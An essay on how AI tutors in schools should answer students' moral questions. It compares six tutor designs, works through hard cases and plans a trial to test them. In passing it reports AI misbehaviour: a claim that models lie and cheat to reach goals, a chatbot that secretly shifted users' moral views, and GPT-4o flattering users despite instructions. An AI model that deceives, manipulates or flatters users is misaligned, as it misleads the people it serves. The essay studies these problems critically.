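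The majority looked closely at how the schools presented the books. The board had given teachers suggested replies to pupils' comments, including one telling a child that a remark about a transgender character was hurtful. The Court said judges should consider the children's age and whether a school presents the material neutrally or in a way that is hostile to religious views and puts "pressure to conform" on pupils.

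Those suggested replies resemble a system prompt. The ruling was about books and lessons, so applying it to AI tutors means arguing by analogy. If a public school instructed a tutor for six-year-olds to correct religious beliefs about sex and gender, parents would have a strong argument that the ruling covers it. Their argument would be much weaker if a 16-year-old asked about abortion and got a balanced answer. The ruling would give them no argument against OpenAI over what ChatGPT tells their child at home, because the constitutional right restrains governments, not private companies.

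The remedy would be hard to apply to a chatbot. A school can tell parents which week a class will read a particular book, but it can't warn them that a student is about to ask a chatbot whether gay sex is wrong. The school would probably have to block such topics or let families refuse the tutor. The ruling therefore gives American public schools a legal reason to prefer neutrality, or silence, on questions where religious families disagree with the school. Hand's advice to teach directly that homosexual acts are not wrong would be risky in those schools unless families could opt out.

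### Character has to come from people

William Bennett helped lead the revival of character education as US education secretary in the 1980s, and Jon Hage founded a company that runs charter schools. In *AI can mimic a teacher, but it cannot shepherd a soul*, Bennett and Hage (2026) welcome a technology that can tutor a struggling student at midnight. But they argue that new tools are "never neutral", because they amplify whatever values are already in the classroom, or the lack of them. They call AI "inherently amoral" and say it can't love a student, notice when a child needs encouragement more than information, or show integrity "by doing right when no one is watching". They fear that students without a firm grounding in judgement and character will have no way to tell whether a chatbot's answers are honest or right.

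Bennett and Hage are right that AI is "never neutral", but their explanation misses part of the problem. They treat AI as an amplifier, whereas Kirgis found that models have leanings of their own, such as treating disloyalty more lightly than Americans do. A school with excellent values can therefore still buy a tutor whose leanings conflict with them. Bennett and Hage also cite a report that leading models will, "by design", lie, cheat and steal to reach their goals. Such dishonesty is usually an unintended result of training, though that is hardly more reassuring.

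Their point about example is stronger. When a teacher admits a mistake or keeps a promise that has become inconvenient, students know that she is giving something up. A chatbot has nothing to lose by praising honesty. But those who accept that students must learn character from people still have to decide what an AI tutor should do when a student asks it about homework at midnight and no teacher is available. Refusing to answer would also teach the student something, perhaps that the question isn't important.

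### Chatbots with approved answers

Some religious and conservative groups have drawn the opposite conclusion and want chatbots that share their values. The leanings that Kirgis measured give them some reason to distrust ordinary chatbots. OpenAI's rules allow developers to build religious or conservative ones, and a religious school might see a religious chatbot as no different from a religious textbook.

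One of the sharpest objections comes from Dennis Petri, who directs an institute for religious freedom and shares some of their views. In Christian Daily International's *The danger of trusting a chatbot with the right opinions*, he describes declining an invitation to help train a conservative chatbot in 2026. He grants that people widely consider existing models liberal, but thinks the project mainly shows how easily anyone can manipulate them. "A worldview that can be installed with a system prompt is not a worldview," he writes. "It is a costume." He makes the same complaint about Gloo, a faith technology company whose chatbot, he says, adjusts its spiritual answers to what the user already believes. He considers the two chatbots the same product, "a machine built to tell you what you already think", and would rather have one that helps him find out when he is wrong.

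For adults who choose their own chatbot, this seems right. For students, the two products differ. A chatbot that adjusts to each user's beliefs will agree with whatever the student already thinks. One with a fixed creed may contradict her, and if her parents or school chose it, it confirms their opinions and not necessarily hers. The danger is then less confirmation bias than indoctrination, which depends on how the tutor handles dissent. A Catholic tutor that explains the Church's reasons for opposing abortion, presents the strongest counterarguments fairly and lets her disagree is teaching directively without indoctrinating her. A tutor that hides the counterarguments, or treats her doubts as a fault, is indoctrinating her, which Hand and Siegel both object to.

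### Keeping AI out of the classroom

Other parents would prefer no tutor at all. Keierleber describes Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother who joined other parents in demanding a moratorium on AI in New York City's classrooms after her son told her that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing printed books. She called the standards that Microsoft accepted "a giant nothingburger". In September 2026 the city announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles soon announced sweeping restrictions for students of all ages. By contrast, the federal education secretary, Linda McMahon, backs AI in classrooms, though evidence of its benefits remains limited, Smith (2026) reports in *Are kids "guinea pigs for chatbots"?*.

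These parents worry mainly about learning and well-being, and seldom about moral questions. A moratorium still leaves more of those questions to teachers and classmates during the school day, which Bennett and Kohlberg would both have liked. But a school's ban doesn't cover students' own devices, where they get the default behavior set by OpenAI or Google.

Even during the school day, districts don't fully control which AI their students encounter. Google is the leading supplier of education technology to American schools. Los Angeles switched off the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices, and Google said that any district refusing its AI features would have to do without Google search as well. Thirty-nine Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. A student who types "Is abortion wrong?" into a search box may get an AI's answer without opening a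 tutor. The school's instructions for its tutor don't apply to that answer, and the school has no control over it unless it can turn the feature off.

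## Design choices for an AI tutor

A school that lets students use an AI tutor has to turn its policy on moral questions into instructions for the model. Most reasonable policies are versions of one of these six designs.

| Design | Instruction to the tutor |
|---|---|
| Decline and refer | Don't answer moral questions; suggest an adult the student could ask. |
| Survey the views | Give the strongest case for each main view, at equal length, without favouring any. |
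| Ask questions only | Ask questions that help the student work out what they think, and don't supply answers. |
| State the standard | Say which moral standard applies and give the reasons for it. |
| Follow set values | Answer according to the list of values from the school or family. |
| Sort first | Work out what kind of question it is, then use whichever of the other designs suits it. |

### Declining and surveying

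A tutor that declines to give moral advice does worst on the homework question. It might reply, "That's a question for someone who knows you. You could ask your teacher or a parent." But the student is thinking about sharing her answers, and her teacher is probably the last person she wants to tell. She is more likely to ask a general assistant, or just send the homework. The best defence of declining is that such a tutor can't give the same bad advice to thousands of students. That is a good reason for caution about family conflicts, where an adult who knows the student has an advantage, but not for refusing to say that copying is unfair.

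A tutor instructed to survey the main views fails on the same question in a different way. It might answer, "Some people see sharing homework as a way of looking after a friend. Others think it's unfair to the class. Both sides have a point." A student will probably conclude that copying is a matter of opinion. Supporters can reply that the instruction asks only for the main views, and hardly any adult seriously defends copying, so a good model would report that people mostly agree that it's wrong. But then the model has to decide which views are worth including, with no guidance on how to choose them.

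### Socratic moral assistants

The idea of a tutor that mainly asks questions has the most theory behind it. Much of this theory comes from Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, who wanted AI to improve people's moral thinking without deciding for them. They opposed building a machine for people simply to obey, because people disagree about which moral theory to build into it and would lose the skill of judging for themselves. With their assistant, the user gives the first answer and has the last word. In between, the assistant does six things:

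- It points out when a judgement depends on false beliefs about the facts.
- It asks what vague words mean.
- It shows where an argument is invalid or two judgements conflict.
- It explains what the main ethical theories and common opinion would make of the judgement.
- It warns users who are too tired or hungry to decide well.
- It advises them on how to carry out their decision.

One AI assistant is supposed to keep asking "why", although the founders of values clarification advised teachers not to. Its sample questions include "What makes you think that?" and "Is this your last reason?"

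In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara (2021) developed the idea into SocrAI, an assistant that would be neutral about values but strict about reasoning. Lara expected critics to say that this leads to scepticism, and answered that many popular moral positions would fail if people had to make them consistent, precise and true to the facts. Unlike values clarification, SocrAI would also help users imagine what other people think and feel, partly through virtual reality. In *Can AI help us be better people*, a Nautilus interview about a more recent version, a proponent still promises that the assistant "won't tell you what is good or wrong".

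*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) objects that Lara and Deckers never specify what pattern of reasoning the assistant should follow. The criticism is fair, because their six functions would let the assistant catch a student's contradictions but not help her weigh loyalty against fairness once her beliefs are consistent.

Lara and Deckers's assistant also supplies facts and theories. *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot* (2024) limits its tutor to questions, partly to prevent it from manipulating students. This offers less protection than it seems to, because questions can steer students too. The paper also tests the tutor on simulated students, so the results don't show whether real students would get annoyed and leave.

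Real students can quit, and they are most likely to do so over the abortion question. A student who wants to know the arguments is asked, "What do you think would make it right or wrong to end a pregnancy?" If she has no idea, more questions won't teach her the arguments. In EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*, the teacher Mike Kentz describes a study in which most middle schoolers offered an AI maths tutor rarely used it, and he points out that answering a tutor's questions is harder than closing the tab. Lara admits that SocrAI would suit only people who already want to examine their lives, which rules out many fourteen-year-olds.

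The best argument for a Socratic tutor is that students think harder about arguments they have to find for themselves. Clarke and Whiting (2026), in *Blackboard's AI Conversations and the Potential of Socratic AI Chatbots*, report that sustained questioning about social justice moved 79 university students of primary education beyond surface-level answers. The result may not hold for younger students, or for students reflecting alone, which is harder than reflecting with a chatbot's prompts. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes another design, in which one AI agent leads a group discussion of an ethical problem and others take part, which partly makes up for the absence of classmates.

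### Stating standards and following a list

A tutor that always states a standard has to take a side on abortion. One company's tutor might reply, "Yes, it's wrong. A fetus is a human being, and it's wrong to kill a human being." Another's might reply, "No. An early fetus can't think or feel, and a woman has the right to decide what happens to her body." Each reply gives a reason and leaves out the obvious objection to it. The reason may not matter much to the reader, since *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* found that advice without a reason also sways people. Supporters of this design can limit it to standards with a decisive justification, such as those on Hand's list. That is probably the right way to use it, but the tutor then needs another design for abortion.

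Letting the school or family choose the values may not solve this problem, because whoever chooses them can have a stake in the tutor's advice. In the grandmother question, suppose the student's exhausted mother filled in the settings and put "family comes first" at the top. The tutor replies, "Your family puts family first, so leave the team and help your grandmother." The mother benefits from this answer, but the student hears it from what looks like an independent adviser.

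Lara and Deckers criticise a similar proposal, in which users choose an adviser that shares their values, such as one set up by Catholic experts. They argue that users don't have to understand how the advice follows from the values, so they would decide no better than before if the machine stopped working. A student whose mother chose the settings hasn't even chosen the values. The best defence of letting parents choose is that they are entitled to pass on their values, and a tutor can do this openly if it tells the student whose values it is using and what people who disagree would say. The school would still need a rule for cases where its list conflicts with the family's.

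### Sorting the question first

The sixth design uses each of the others where it works best. *Modularizing Educational LLM-Agency for Fostering Responsible Learning Assistance* (Gabelmann, Jahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for exercises built this way. A first model classifies each message and passes it to one of four modules, which give hints, explain concepts, check a student's solution, or handle safety and anything else. Each module has its own system prompt, so developers can trace a bad reply to one module and fix that module without changing the others.

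A tutor for moral questions could use the same structure, with these checks in order:

1. Could someone be in danger? If so, the tutor gives a fixed safety reply and alerts an adult.
2. Do the arguments and everyone's basic rights both support one answer? If so, it states the standard and the reasons.
3. Does the answer depend mainly on the student's own life? If so, it asks questions.
4. In all other cases, it surveys the main views.

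The tutor uses the school's or family's list when students ask what their school or religion teaches. It declines to answer questions that need an adult, such as those about medical decisions.

**The homework question** stops at the second check. The tutor replies, "Yes, it's wrong. The others did the work themselves, so it isn't fair to them, and your friend won't be any better prepared for the test. There are other ways to help. Would you rather go through the first problem together, or plan what to say when your friend asks?" If the student adds that her friend's mother is in hospital, the tutor keeps its answer about copying, but it can say that this is a good reason for the teacher to allow more time and offer to help write a message asking for it.

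Huxley (2026), in *What is the role of AI tutors in dialogic education?*, worries about "early closure", when a tutor resolves a question before the child has had time to think about it. Opening with "Yes, it's wrong" carries this risk, but it answers the student's direct question and leaves open the harder problem of what to say to her friend.

**The abortion question** reaches the fourth check, where the tutor could say, "People who know the arguments well still disagree. Many who think it's wrong say a fetus is already a human being with a right to live. Many who think it's acceptable say an early fetus can't yet think or feel, or that nobody should have to stay pregnant against her will. Others think it depends on the stage of the pregnancy or the reason. Which would you like to look at first? If this is about your own life, a doctor or an adult you trust can help too." Developers should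 vary which side comes first. A teacher who shares Stenhouse's worry about summaries can give the tutor two good articles to use instead.

**The grandmother question** stops at the third check. The tutor might reply, "That's a hard choice, and both things matter. What does your grandmother need help with, and who else could do some of it?" It then asks, one question at a time, what the student has promised the team, whom the decision affects, and whether she has talked to her mother and her coach. The tutor can say plainly that promises matter and that people should help relatives in need, but it lets her decide how to weigh them. If she turns out to be the only person giving her grandmother her medicine, the first check applies and an adult has to know.

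The strongest objection to this design is that whoever drafts the checks decides the moral questions. People who disagree about whether gay sex is wrong will also disagree about whether the second check settles that question. The objection is correct, but somebody makes these decisions under every design. With this one, the school can publish the checks with examples, and parents and teachers can object to a particular line.

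Some evidence supports switching between styles. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested five models with four personas: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three. Coders rated their replies to six dilemmas from 1 to 7 on six qualities. The virtue exemplar came first overall, but only because the researchers multiplied each persona's average by a score for evenness across the six qualities. Before that adjustment, the Socratic persona averaged 5.95 and the virtue exemplar 5.64. The researchers also scripted the users' messages, so the study doesn't show which persona helps a real person.

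### Four hard cases for the sorting tutor

**Sometimes the tutor can't tell what kind of question a student is asking.** "Is it wrong to tell on someone?" could be about a copied worksheet or a violent parent. The tutor should ask one question: "What did they do? You don't have to say who." If the student won't explain, it can give an answer for each case: "If someone is getting hurt, tell an adult today, even if you promised not to. If it's something small, you could talk to the person first." When a tutor can't tell whether a question is settled, surveying the views is usually safer, because even if that's a mistake, the student hears the reasons. The exception is any question that touches on whether some people count for less than others, and the school should list those as settled in advance.

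If a student pushes for the tutor's opinion on abortion, it can reply, "This tutor doesn't take a side on abortion, because people who know the arguments still disagree and it talks to many students. If you say what you think, it will give you the best objection." The tutor shouldn't claim to have no leaning, because tests show that models do lean. It also shouldn't tell the student that "value judgments are subjective", as Wu and colleagues' example of a perfectly neutral reply does. That claim is relativism, and a tutor trained to score well on their scale would teach it.

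**The student's considered value is cruel.** Suppose a boy says he has thought it over and likes making a younger pupil cry because weak people deserve it. He may meet all seven criteria of values clarification. He could also pass SocrAI's tests, because his beliefs may be consistent and he may enjoy imagining the victim's feelings. The tutor has to stop clarifying and say, "No. Hurting him for fun is wrong, and being weaker doesn't make him matter less. What's been going on between you?" The younger pupil may also need protection, so the tutor should pass the boy's message to an adult.

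**A question about values may signal a risk of suicide.** A student writes, "Would it be selfish if I just wasn't around any more?" The tutor should reply, "Are you thinking about ending your life? Please tell an adult near you now, or call the emergency number. Someone at school will see this message and contact you." Surveying views on selfishness instead would be a serious failure. Wu and colleagues want questioning to stop as soon as a risk appears, but they suggest detecting a crisis by words such as "suicide" and "despair", neither of which this student used. The model therefore needs to consider the whole message, and trained staff need to write the reply in advance and make sure someone is on duty. The alert should go to the school's safeguarding staff rather than automatically to a parent, who may be part of the problem.

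### Age, "I", privacy and memory

A student's age should change how a tutor explains a standard, but not whether the standard is right. A seven-year-old needs one short reason why copying is unfair, and would get little from "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?", another of Lara and Deckers's sample questions. If she asks about abortion, the tutor can explain the word in a sentence and suggest asking a parent. A fifteen-year-old who asks should get the full survey. If the tutor misjudges a student's age under this rule, its answer will be too simple or too long, but it will still apply the same moral standards.

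According to *Should an AI tutor for kids say "I"?* (Hills and Henkel, 2026), England's guidance is that chatbots for learning should not call themselves "I", in case children form unhealthy relationships with them. In one study the paper describes, replacing "I" with "The system" made no difference to how human or trustworthy a chatbot seemed, though adding a voice made it seem more human. In another, how much people used a chatbot affected their wellbeing more than whether it had an expressive voice. Both studies tested adults, so children may respond differently, but limiting late-night use would probably do more good than banning "I".

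When a tutor claims feelings by saying "I'd be so hurt if my friend did that," it also claims a friendship it doesn't have, which sets a bad example in a lesson on honesty. Lara wanted no human form and no imitation of emotion, so that users would stay independent enough to disagree.

It is harder to decide whether adults should be able to read the chats. Kentz has students' conversations with AI graded, and caps them at about ten messages to keep the marking manageable. Grading makes sense for maths, but on moral questions it would encourage students to write what the teacher wants to read, and nobody would ask about copying. Complete privacy also has risks. The 2024 Socratic chatbot was meant to run on the student's own device, which makes it harder to alert an adult when a question is a cry for help.

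Gabelmann and colleagues propose that teachers set the aims and watch for patterns instead of following every exchange. A school could let teachers see how many questions of each type students ask, along with anonymous samples, and let them open a conversation that shows a student's name only after a safety alert. Parents of young children can reasonably expect to see more. Whatever rule applies, the tutor should explain it to students before they type anything.

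Memory lets a tutor follow up on a student's decisions. If she planned to see her coach on Monday, the tutor can ask on Tuesday how it went, which is close to what the last two criteria of values clarification require. But a tutor that remembers she is religious may slant its summary of views on abortion to suit her, and reminding her what she thought in September may make it harder for her to change her mind. The tutor should remember plans for a few weeks, forget opinions on open questions, and let her see and delete what it has stored.

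### Keeping clarification from becoming flattery

Telling a questioning tutor not to flatter students may not work well. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) coded all 17,930 messages from two rounds of a trial in which young adults discussed their careers with GPT-4o. In the main round, the model had instructions not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it praised or reassured people in 52% of its replies and challenged them in 1.2%. In the earlier round, whose instructions didn't ask for challenge, it challenged people in 1.1% of its replies.

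The model was better at following some rules that can be checked by counting. When told to keep replies to one or two sentences, it did so 72% of the time. Nepal and colleagues therefore suggest replacing vague rules with countable ones, such as at most one affirming phrase per reply and no praise in a reply that asks for a decision. They also propose using a second model only to produce one counterpoint per session, and logging whether the student receives it. They haven't tested these changes. Models can break countable rules too. GPT-4o asked several questions at once in about 40% of its replies even when told to ask one. Newer models may do better, but a school would need to check the transcripts to find out.

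People who received more praise ended the trial no worse off, but they were discussing career plans, and praising one side of a quarrel may still do harm. People who were asked more often to make a choice ended with more doubts about their career plans, even allowing for their doubts at the start. When someone declined to choose, the model nearly always repeated the request, and the decisions that followed were the most weakly worded. Indecisive people also attract more of these requests, so the pressure may not have caused the doubt. Still, a tutor loses nothing by asking for a decision once and accepting "I don't know", much as Raths advised teachers in the 1960s.

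Two more countable rules would help with the grandmother question. The tutor should ask about at least one other person the decision affects. It should also replace "That makes sense" with a plain restatement, such as "So you'd keep playing, and your mother would go on doing most of the caring." The restatement shows that the tutor has understood without implying approval, and it brings the mother back into the conversation.

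### A trial to compare the designs

These arguments can narrow the choice of design, but only a trial with students can show how the designs compare in practice. A useful trial would last a term and have four groups. Three would use the same AI tutor for schoolwork, set up to decline moral questions, to ask questions only, or to sort first. The fourth would discuss moral dilemmas with classmates. The group with the declining tutor would be an active control, doing other work with the tutor while the other three groups worked on the same dilemmas.

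The first outcome is the reasons students give. Some weeks after the lessons, students would write about new dilemmas without the tutor. Raters who don't know which group a student was in would count the relevant reasons and note whether the student states the best objection to her own view and mentions everyone affected.

The second is drift towards the tutor's view. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, show how to measure it. They had 53 adults rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of them with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change the ratings. Where it argued for a stricter view, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot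 no more convincing than one that chatted about other things.

One weakness of the experiment is that the chatbot argued low ratings up and high ratings down, which is how extreme ratings tend to move anyway. The comparison ratings, which averaged 5.4, mixed high and low ones, so these movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this tendency as the explanation for their result. The four-group trial would avoid the problem by comparing students who started from the same rating but used different tutors. Before the trial, researchers would put each dilemma to each tutor many times to find out which way it leans. They should report results on copying and abortion separately, because movement towards the tutor's view would be welcome on copying but a warning sign on abortion.

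The third outcome is behaviour. Software can now record which students change their answers while marking their own tests, as Hartshorne and May did by hand. Researchers would need parents' consent and should explain the test to students afterwards. They should also use several tasks, because a single task would show less of the tutor's effect. If two honesty tasks correlate at 0.20, as they did in the 1920s, a tutor that raised students' general honesty by 0.24 standard deviations would raise scores on one task by only about 0.11 standard deviations, and the total score on four tasks by about 0.17.

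The average effect that Brown and colleagues found for character education, 0.24, is a reasonable starting point for the size of the trial. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect *g* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *g*² = 2 × 7.84 / 0.0576 ≈ 273 students.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. This assumes that researchers assign students one by one. *Intraclass Correlation Values for Planning Group Randomized Trials in Education* explains that they often have to assign whole classes or schools instead. Classmates resemble one another, so each extra student in a class adds less information. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.05 and each class has 25 students, the sample has to grow by a factor of

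1 + (25 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.2,

which makes about 600 students, or 24 classes, per group. The assumed 0.05 makes a big difference. At 0.02 each group would need about 400 students, and at 0.10 about 930. Parker, Nunns and colleagues, in *Patterns of intra-cluster correlation coefficients in school-based cluster randomised controlled trials*, examined five British trials to give researchers realistic values for pupils' social and emotional outcomes, and anyone planning this trial should check the assumption against them.

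Software can give each student in a class a different tutor, so researchers could avoid recruiting many of the extra students that assigning whole classes requires. Students would compare answers, which would make the groups more alike. But even if this reduced the effect by a quarter, to 0.18, about 485 students per group would be enough. Assigning whole classes would require fewer students only if comparing answers removed more than about a third of the effect. The group that discusses the dilemmas with classmates still needs whole classes.

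The trial would assign classes to four groups and compare the declining tutor with each of the other three. Allowing for three comparisons requires a stricter significance level, which raises the number of students needed to about 800 per group. The total would be 3,200 students in 128 classes, roughly half as many children as the federal trial of character programmes followed. A trial of this size would probably still fail to detect a difference of 0.17 in behaviour. The questions-only and sorting tutors may also differ less from each other than either does from the declining tutor. If the difference between them is 0.12, half of Brown's average, the trial would need four times the basic 600, or 2,400 students in each of those two groups.
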